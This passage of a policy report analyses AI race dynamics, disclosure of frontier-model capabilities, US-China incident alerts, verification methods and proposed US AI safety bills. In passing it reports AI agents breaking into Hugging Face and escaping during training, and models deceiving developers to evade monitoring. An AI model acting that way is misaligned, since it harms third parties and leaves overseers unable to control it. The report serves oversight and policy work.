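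This changes the conclusion about information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, discovering a wide gap reduces risk more than discovering a narrow one increases it. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but no government can choose it because every developer knows roughly what its own models can do.

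They illustrate the pattern with four cases.

| | Rivals close together | Leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race | The United States rushed to build long-range missiles |
| Capabilities known | The United States sped up its satellite programme after the Soviet Sputnik launch | Most states accepted the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons |

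The four cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, and each has other explanations. South Africa, for instance, also feared sanctions if anyone found out.

The decisiveness of the AI race is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and researchers know what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the work became secret and hurried. Frontier models mostly improve on earlier models by known methods, which suggests high decisiveness. The leading American companies are also close together. GPT-5.5 reportedly matched Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities within about a month. If the race is both decisive and close, publishing exactly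 how far each company has got could make it more dangerous.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness matter too, both states choose less safety, because each bears the burden of its own precautions while the other shares the benefit. If winner and loser matter equally and enmity is at its maximum, safety can fall by half. This version fits AI well, because AI systems can cause harm whether or not their developer wins the race, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

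A larger lead can make a race less dangerous or more so, depending partly on how hostile the rivals are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. Citing related work, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap between bitter enemies can increase the risk.

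### When a report reaches a rival

Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report to a developer's own government, so the finding about public knowledge doesn't apply directly. The finding becomes relevant if the information gets out or the government acts on it.

If the information leaked or a spy obtained it, a foreign rival would learn how close the race is. Officials might also pass the information on deliberately. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing reports of dangerous capabilities with competing developers, which would reveal how far the reporting company had got. Even if the reports left out the model's design, competitors would still learn that someone had developed those capabilities.

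Governments also reveal part of a secret finding when they act on it publicly. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it showed foreign intelligence services that US officials considered the model dangerous.

The most serious possibility is that a report prompts a government to start its own programme. Security officials who learn that a model can break into networks may want it for their own operations, and NSPM-11 already directs US agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the memorandum, argues that states can see little of their rivals' military use of AI, so when one speeds up, others feel pressure to catch up. Disclosure to a civilian testing body such as CAISI carries less of this danger than disclosure to the NSA, although the two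 agencies can share what they learn.

Much of what rivals want to know is already public. Anyone can test a released model, and companies advertise their models' test scores. Secrecy matters mainly for unreleased models, which are also the ones officials know least about.

### Does reporting cost the United States its lead?

The usual objection to disclosure is that it would delay American models and shrink the US lead over China. The American think tank IFP puts that lead at about eight months. Other estimates in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, range from three months to about seven. A 30-day wait for every new American model, but not for Chinese ones, would shrink an eight-month lead by about an eighth.

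Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this objection some support, because in the model a leader with a smaller lead takes more risks. At an enmity of 0.4, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.175 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 56%. But a small improvement in relations would offset that increase, since lowering enmity to 0.35 brings the chance back to 50%.

The lead could shrink by an eighth at most. The 30-day window delays a release, but the company's researchers keep working on the next model during that time. A written report takes some staff time and need not delay anything.

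The military version of the argument appears in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which declared that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. Yet The Cipher Brief points out that armed forces take years to turn a new AI model into an advantage on the battlefield, so a few months' lead in models matters little to them. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, whoever puts them to use fastest has the advantage. Early government access helps with that, because defence agencies can start working with a model before anyone else has it.

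Disclosure can even lengthen a lead. IFP cites an American industry estimate that the US lead would grow by about seven months if Chinese companies were stopped from distilling US models, which means training their own models on the US models' answers. The industry has an interest in a high figure, but even a fifth of that gain would outweigh a full 30-day delay. Developers have to share what they see to stop distillation, because a customer blocked by one company can move to another.

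### The missile gap

Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also speed up a race. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

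Khrushchev probably hoped that the Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind, but they competed harder instead. Albert Einstein regretted his part in an earlier race, saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

In the race model, such a mistake could make disaster much more likely. With an enmity of 0.4 and a true lead of 0.2, a well-informed leader accepts a 50% risk of disaster. If the leader wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it halves its safety level, and the risk rises to 75%.

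Disclosure by AI developers would only partly guard against a mistake like this. The Air Force was wrong about Soviet missiles, and no report from an American manufacturer could have corrected that. But disclosure could help officials who know only the released American models and so may underestimate their own side's lead. They also need good information about the other side, such as CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about six months further behind than the company's own figures suggested.

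Institutions may also prefer the alarming estimate. The Air Force stood to receive more missiles if officials believed the Soviet Union was ahead, and an AI company that wants lighter rules or government support gains if officials think China is close behind. Officials therefore have good reason to get evidence about Chinese models from testers with no commercial interest in the result.

Learning the truth didn't stop the American build-up. The factories and military plans already existed by then, and four years later the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles. If disclosure is to prevent an AI race based on a mistake, officials need the facts before they commit to large programmes.

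### When shared facts allow restraint

States sometimes hold back from an arms race because they know how they compare with their rivals. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race would have been futile because everyone could see how far behind they were. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for renouncing the bomb. *The IAEA Solution* models this kind of bargain. A trailing state agrees not to pursue one technology, the leader shares other discoveries, and both keep the agreement because each is better off than in a race.

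A similar bargain over AI would require the leading country to know it was ahead and the other side to believe it. The Cipher Brief reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that talks with China were possible "because we are in the lead". On this view, an honest estimate of the lead helps diplomacy. Such an estimate could also tempt the leading country to refuse any limits, especially if it expects its lead to grow.

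People inside the industry have also called for restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP, which assessed their letter, thinks slowing down would be justified only above carefully chosen risk thresholds. Officials would need information from inside a company to tell whether it had crossed one of these thresholds.

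### What Chinese developers tell their government

China required filings from AI companies before the United States did. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. They must describe each algorithm's type and uses and submit a safety assessment.

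Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended this system to generative AI, which produces text or images. A company offering such a service to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence opinion. If the authorities inspect the company, it must explain the source and amount of its training data, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

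The assessments mainly concern what a chatbot tells its users. A 2024 technical document called for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as undermining the socialist system, discrimination and violating trade secrets. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The 2023 rules set no compute threshold and require no test of whether a model can break into networks or help make a weapon. They also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The Chinese government may therefore lack information about models that companies keep for themselves, much as Western governments do.

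Chinese officials have other ways to find out. Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief, points to the government oversight and legal obligations that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent work under. A separate rule, in force since September 2021, requires makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. A Chinese company that used AI to find such flaws in its own software would have to tell the state before many of its customers could install a fix. The rule also forbids anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker, which could limit what a Chinese company put into an international alert.

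China's regulator publishes lists of registered services and the companies behind them, but not the assessments. Perez says China also has models it has not made public, so its gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

IFP recommends that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI put more effort into collecting information on Chinese laboratories' executives, research leaders and computer systems, and on Chinese regulators. China presumably has the same interest in CAISI and the NSA. If both sides succeed, each government will learn what developers confidentially report to the other, but without the trust that an open exchange might build.

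### The distillation advisory

American developers hold some of the best evidence about Chinese AI, because Chinese companies use their products. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

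According to the advisory, the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. They sought the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their final answers. The agencies consider this the core of the companies' development strategy, but accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

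The advisory matters for estimates of the race because a Chinese developer whose model owes much of its ability to American models may be less able to take the lead by itself than the model's scores suggest. But the advisory also shows how quickly a lead can shrink. The agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and CAISI and UK AISI were already examining Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot got the data through the product Anthropic was selling, and a developer can prevent this only by watching its customers more closely or selling to fewer of them.

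The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models and given the wrong dates. An error of a few months doesn't refute the accusation, but officials need accurate dates to judge how far behind a rival is.

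The agencies ask developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare their records, because each sees only part of a campaign. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. That could harm honest customers who are suspected by mistake. A government that knew how often companies made this mistake could judge whether the measure was worth the harm.

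### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks.

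Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House nevertheless said that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold their next high-level exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

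If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, US officials could not warn Beijing until the company told them or the hospital noticed. A warning channel between governments therefore depends on developers disclosing incidents to their own governments. In July, OpenAI took up to 11 days after discovering the Hugging Face attack to make its role public. That would be far too slow if another government had to decide whether a foreign army was attacking it.

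An incident alert also carries less risk than a report on capabilities. It can describe what an agent did, which systems it reached and how to stop it, without revealing how the company trained the model or what the company's next model can do. The alert will still reveal something about capability, since a break-in shows what the model could break into. Even so, the race models give more reason to worry about rivals comparing progress than about one rival warning another of an incident.

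### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that made broader promises. Its text, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Early reports named fewer countries. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) listed six and said the declaration was open to new signatories.

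The signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They want governments and companies to classify incidents in the same way and to exchange timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control and other warning signs. Common categories would be an improvement, because the theft of a model's weights is currently a reportable incident in the EU, but in California only if someone is hurt.

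The declaration's wording is much weaker on how this would work. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for an alert and name nobody to receive it. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

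The United States and China did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed for themselves, so the alerts could still cover some of the strongest American models. That may put the two companies in an awkward position, because the declaration doesn't specify which government a company should alert first. The White House has already asked both companies to let US agencies test new models before Britain does, and it might want to hear about incidents first as well.

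Governments that signed also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would help countries without their own testing body. In a close race, though, a table ranking every developer's latest unreleased model would be the kind of public information that Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about. Publishing test methods, safeguard weaknesses that developers have since fixed, and results for released models would give most of the benefit with less risk.

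### A global framework

Two weeks later, in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a wider framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He said more openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

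The next day he told the UN Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Common methods would make it harder for a government or company to exaggerate. DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed by six months about the same model, partly because they had used different tests. A method that both countries accepted would make a new missile gap less likely.

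The UN has no power to test a company's model without permission, so it would depend on the information member states chose to send. The United States and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, could each veto any attempt there to compel them. A UN framework might work better at first for reporting incidents, since an escaped AI agent can harm small countries even if they build no frontier models.

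### Preparing to verify

States rarely accept limits on a dangerous technology unless they can check that others are keeping to them. Several of the 23 recommendations in IFP's report are meant to have ways of checking AI agreements ready before anyone needs them. The report recommends using the US dialogue with China to draft guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress and to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. It doesn't propose that either country agree to a limit now.

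The technologies would let an inspector learn how a data centre is being used without seeing the company's secrets.

| Method | How it works | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices record simple measurements, such as how much power the machines draw | Probably whether the centre is training a model or serving customers |
| Chip mechanisms | Protected hardware in the chips confirms facts about how they are used | Whether a specific claim is true |
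| Spot checks | An automatic system repeats a small sample of the calculations | Whether the centre did the work it declared |
| AI inspector | A trusted AI system examines the records, gives a short answer and then erases its memory | Whether the operator broke the agreement |

None of these methods is ready, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP proposes that CAISI and the industry jointly lead a consortium to build prototypes, run prize competitions and construct a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. In the most ambitious competition, teams would make mock agreements with each other and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. This is a sensible way to test the tools, because states would have strong reasons to try to defeat them.

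IFP also wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside frontier companies. This matters for verification because an agency that can't measure how fast an American company is automating its own research wouldn't know what to ask for in a Chinese one.

IFP thinks American companies could publish general measurements, such as how much performance improves with more computing, without helping China much, because the leading companies in both countries probably know them already. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Officials would need the companies' help to tell the two apart, but companies have reasons to call almost anything a breakthrough.

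Verification equipment works only in a data centre that the inspectors know about. IFP therefore proposes that intelligence agencies look for undeclared ones, using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales. A satellite can show that a large building is giving off heat, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The owner would have to allow a meter inside to establish that.

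## What would the proposed laws change?

Apart from what California requires, US officials learn about an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to tell them. Several proposals in Congress, none of them law yet, would make this disclosure mandatory, and the latest would also let officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. Trahan has since revised that bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. On 2 December, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR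 Act the next day.

Two narrower House bills deal with incidents and with testing by the NSA. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June, and Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic in October. The table compares all eight proposals. The reporting details for the FRONTIER Act come from the July version.

| Proposal | What triggers a duty | What officials receive | Who tests | What officials can do | Effect on state law |
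|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Discovery of dangerous activity in a model that Commerce covers | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and incidents, within 7 days | No testing duty | Alert congressional leaders within 48 hours | None reported |
| Great American AI Act | Revenue above $50 million, with more duties above $500 million | Risk frameworks, release reports, incidents within 15 days | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Fine a company $1 million per violation | Overrides some state AI laws for three years |
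| FRONTIER Act | Developer's size | Frameworks, model cards, owners, incidents within 72 hours | Private verifiers | Block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws alone |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Verifiers' findings | Private verifiers | Refuse a licence | Leaves stronger laws alone |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Frameworks, incidents, evaluators' results | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release, or halt a model in an emergency | Leaves stronger laws alone |
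| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a very powerful model | Full access to the model | The NSA | Examine the model before release | None reported |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Planned release of a top model, plus yearly audits | Test access, audits, incidents, data on automated AI research | CAISI and certified private assessors | Recommend safeguards | Overrides state laws on frontier safety |
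| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation | Notice of an imminent danger within 72 hours | Registered private evaluators | Block a model, but only for an imminent catastrophe | Overrides some state AI laws |

### Reports without a veto

Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require the least of developers. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover after consulting developers and other experts. If a foreign agency copied a covered model's weights, the developer would have a week to tell Commerce, even if nobody was hurt. California and New York currently require no such report. The bill would give Commerce no new power over the model, and it would not help officials find dangers that the developer had missed.

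The effect of the broader bills also depends on what counts as an incident. The Great American AI Act does not require actual harm, but unlike the state laws it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the July FRONTIER Act, three of the four kinds of critical incident involve no harm. OpenAI's blueprint covers unauthorised access to sensitive weights but refers to incidents "involving deployed models", so it might not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

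A vague definition can delay a reporting duty for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, cites the 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after that law passed, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. Moran's bill leaves its thresholds to the Commerce Department and could face the same delay. Congress could avoid much of the delay by naming a few clear cases in the law, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting on someone else's computers without permission.

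OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. The public would learn more than it does now, since the administration has paused most of CAISI's reports. The proposal would restrain a company that fears embarrassment more than losing a month to a rival.

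### The power to block

Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to stop dangerous models. Under MONITOR, a developer can't release an advanced model until the regulator approves it. Under the other two, officials have to find a danger and intervene. If the regulator is short of staff, MONITOR's licensing rule would hold back safe models, while the other two acts may let dangerous ones through.

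Anthropic's draft allows blocking on much narrower grounds. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It would be difficult to establish from testing that a risk is imminent. UK AISI's tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened company network, but a test result doesn't show that anyone is about to use the model that way. Officials might have to wait for signs of a planned attack, and by then attackers would have the model.

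Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is plausible if the new test would replace existing powers. For example, the Fable 5 jailbreak would almost certainly not have met Anthropic's standard for blocking a model. Anthropic has an interest in preventing a repeat, and it told Politico that the draft reflects proposals it has promoted since June.

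Developers have some reason to prefer a law that gives the government real power to block models over the present arrangement. A statute can set out the grounds for an order, the evidence officials need and a route of appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) provides for due process and limits the emergency power to "a serious and immediate danger". That wording is close to Anthropic's, but it applies only to emergency halts. For ordinary releases, the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

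A blocking power would give developers another reason to test less or to understate problems. This would matter less under the SAFE AI Act than under the other bills, because evaluators inside the company could see the test records for themselves.

### Models that never leave the company

Of the three new bills, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as requiring tests before internal deployment. A licence or an NSA review tied to release would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research. OpenAI's blueprint covers such models through periodic assessments by outside experts, who would also look at internal monitoring and at how far AI is automating AI research. These assessments could easily come months after staff start using a new model.

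Even the SAFE AI Act might miss the start of an incident like the Hugging Face attack, because agents can escape during training and testing, before staff use them for ordinary work. To cover these cases, the law would have to define internal deployment by what a model can access, such as the internet or the company's source code, rather than by what the company calls the project.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing and other inputs used to build them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal in the table goes nearly as far. To enforce a limit on automated research, CAISI would need regular figures on how much of a company's research AI is doing, so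 this part of the bill would turn an optional disclosure into one of the most important.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under this rule, for example, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI. The final text should specify whether a victim's lawyers may use the developer's incident report as evidence.

### Government testers or private ones

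The Great American AI Act introduced the "independent verification organization", a private body that the government licenses to audit developers. CAISI would certify these bodies, and large developers would have to hire one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts also rely on these bodies. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but that competing verifiers could if they are accountable for real-world outcomes (Capitol Releases).

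Competition among verifiers could also weaken testing, because developers may choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but a strict evaluator could still lose next year's contract. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors remain independent. These reports would be a useful check, but Congress would learn that auditors had lost their independence only after it happened.

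The American AI Security Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would assign AI testing to the NSA. The tests would check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The NSA can draw on secret intelligence, but it knows far more about hacking than about pathogens. Mills's account of the bill includes no test for loss of control.

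Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators who do not depend on a developer's fees would work inside the companies, much like the resident examiners Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. Schiff wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas, but the bill he introduced in December relies on private verifiers for testing.

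OpenAI proposes that CAISI test models before release and that private assessors certified by CAISI check developers periodically. This division is sensible because it gives each the work it does best. The proposal would also let CAISI give grants to new assessment organisations, which would make them somewhat less dependent on developers.

### Could CAISI do the work?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first testing agreements in August 2024. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. There is no reliable current figure for CAISI's staff or budget, so the best way to estimate what it would need is from the work it would have to do.

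Suppose six developers each release six models a year that need testing. UK AISI's first two levels of testing take up to four weeks together, so 36 models would need 144 weeks of testing. With 48 working weeks in a year, CAISI would have three assessments under way at any time:

36 × 4 / 48 = 3

If each assessment needs a team of eight, CAISI would need 24 testers. Testing every model again before internal use would double that number. Twelve resident examiners at each of six companies would add 72 people. The costs below assume $300,000 a year per person, including overheads, and about $150,000 of computing per assessment. The computing budget would pay for three demanding cyber tests of 300 runs each, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

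| Task | Assessments a year | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 36 | 24 | $13 million |
| Test before internal use as well | 72 | 48 | $25 million |
| Add resident examiners | 72 | 120 | $47 million |

These figures are rough and leave out biological trials with human participants, classified computers and the staff who would write standards and license auditors. Still, they suggest that the $84 million a year IFP recommends would be about right for the SAFE AI Act. CAISI could probably test most releases with modest growth, since 36 a year is about one and a half times its past average. It would have to triple that pace to cover internal use as well.

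Staffing CAISI would be harder than funding it, because it would need more than 100 people from the very small pool of specialists that Brundage and colleagues describe. OpenAI suggests letting CAISI hire quickly and pay competitively, as the government did for its semiconductor programme, and bringing in engineers from industry on temporary assignments. Handing the tests to private verifiers would not avoid the shortage, since they would recruit from the same pool.

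Releases also tend to cluster. If all six developers launched a model in the same month and CAISI could test only three at once, the last three would wait four weeks for testing to start. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, even if the cause was a lack of staff or hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out the tests. A developer could also schedule its launch for a busy month, when CAISI would be more likely to miss the deadline.

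OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because an underfunded agency should not be able to delay every product in the industry by accident. A better rule might extend the deadline once, by a few weeks, if the first tests found a serious danger. Developers could release other models on time.

### The wait before duties begin

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders almost immediately after it passed, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most duties would begin in December 2028.

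Eighteen months is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. Models took about that long to go from failing UK AISI's expert-level cyber exercises to beating its hardest simulated network. Earlier reporting duties started much sooner, with Biden's order and California's law both taking effect about three months after signing.

Part of the reason for the wait is that CAISI would need time to hire if, as estimated, it has to double or triple its testing. Companies also can't meet safety standards until someone writes them. For these reasons, OpenAI proposes phasing in new duties and making CAISI evaluations compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. The proposal sets no deadline for this, so Congress could postpone the requirement indefinitely by underfunding CAISI.

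Reporting needs much less preparation than compulsory testing. Developers already write system cards and internal safety reviews, and an official with a secure inbox can receive a notice of stolen weights. Congress could make developers start filing incident reports and summaries of internal use within 90 days, and leave compulsory testing until later. The reports would also show officials which companies and models to test first. The emergency power makes early reporting more important, because the Commerce Secretary can't halt a model without knowing about it.

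### What companies object to

Companies have mainly demanded a single national rule. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on frontier safety but leave states free to legislate on, for example, child protection and electricity. The Great American AI Act would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws on this scale.

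The companies have a fair point that duplicate reports waste time, especially during an incident. A federal law could solve that by letting a company send one form to every government, without stopping California from asking for more. The three newest bills all leave stronger state laws in place. Meanwhile, Mills reports that in September California's Governor Newsom ordered work on independent oversight and a possible AI kill switch.

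NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, warned that the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The fear is reasonable, but OpenAI proposes yearly independent audits and Anthropic proposes periodic evaluations, so two of the companies with the most to lose evidently consider the risk manageable. The criminal penalty for federal employees who leak trade secrets would not cover a private verifier's staff, so the bills that rely on verifiers need their own secrecy rules.

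### Open-weight models

A licensing requirement would be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. A company that sells access to a model can fix or withdraw it later, so a regulator might approve it with conditions. Nobody can recall published weights, so a cautious regulator would refuse open-weight models more often than equally capable closed ones. Universities and small firms that depend on open models would lose the most.

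The same fact is also the best reason to test open-weight models before release, since an emergency halt order would come too late afterward. A rule could account for both points by applying only above a capability level and by comparing each model with those anyone can already download. A new open-weight model that is no better at hacking than last year's models adds little danger. The Great American AI Act's revenue test would also exempt many small developers, although a small group can publish a dangerous model.

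American licences could not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing weights in China. If the rules discouraged open American models, more customers would probably turn to Chinese ones, and US officials would learn less about what people were using. Gottheimer has introduced a separate bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off federal systems, and OpenAI proposes banning all unevaluated frontier models from those systems. Neither measure would stop a hospital or a criminal from using the models. CAISI can still test a foreign model once its weights are public, so a law that paid for such tests and let CAISI publish the results would help address the risks from foreign models that licences can't cover.

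### Are the bills strong enough?

Critics who want stricter rules object that the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier may have little to measure a company against except its own promises. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the reporting rules in the bill's July version but notes that officials could learn a lot and still act only on large events. The revision adds a power to block. MONITOR is stricter about release, but critics object that a company may have used a model internally for months before it is licensed.

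The SAFE AI Act addresses most of these criticisms but would create the most work for the government. If CAISI failed to hire enough evaluators, companies might wait a long time for approval or get it after only a superficial review. If the regulator rushed a test and approved a dangerous model, the approval could do harm by reassuring customers. A weaker law with properly funded testers might therefore protect people better than a stronger law without them.

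### Prospects in Congress

The proposals also differ on which agency should be in charge. Gottheimer and Lawler chose the NSA. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require any developer above a compute threshold to undergo testing by the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A bill that Senator Mark Warner's office published in July would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). If several of these bills passed, a developer could have to answer to as many as four agencies, each with its own test.

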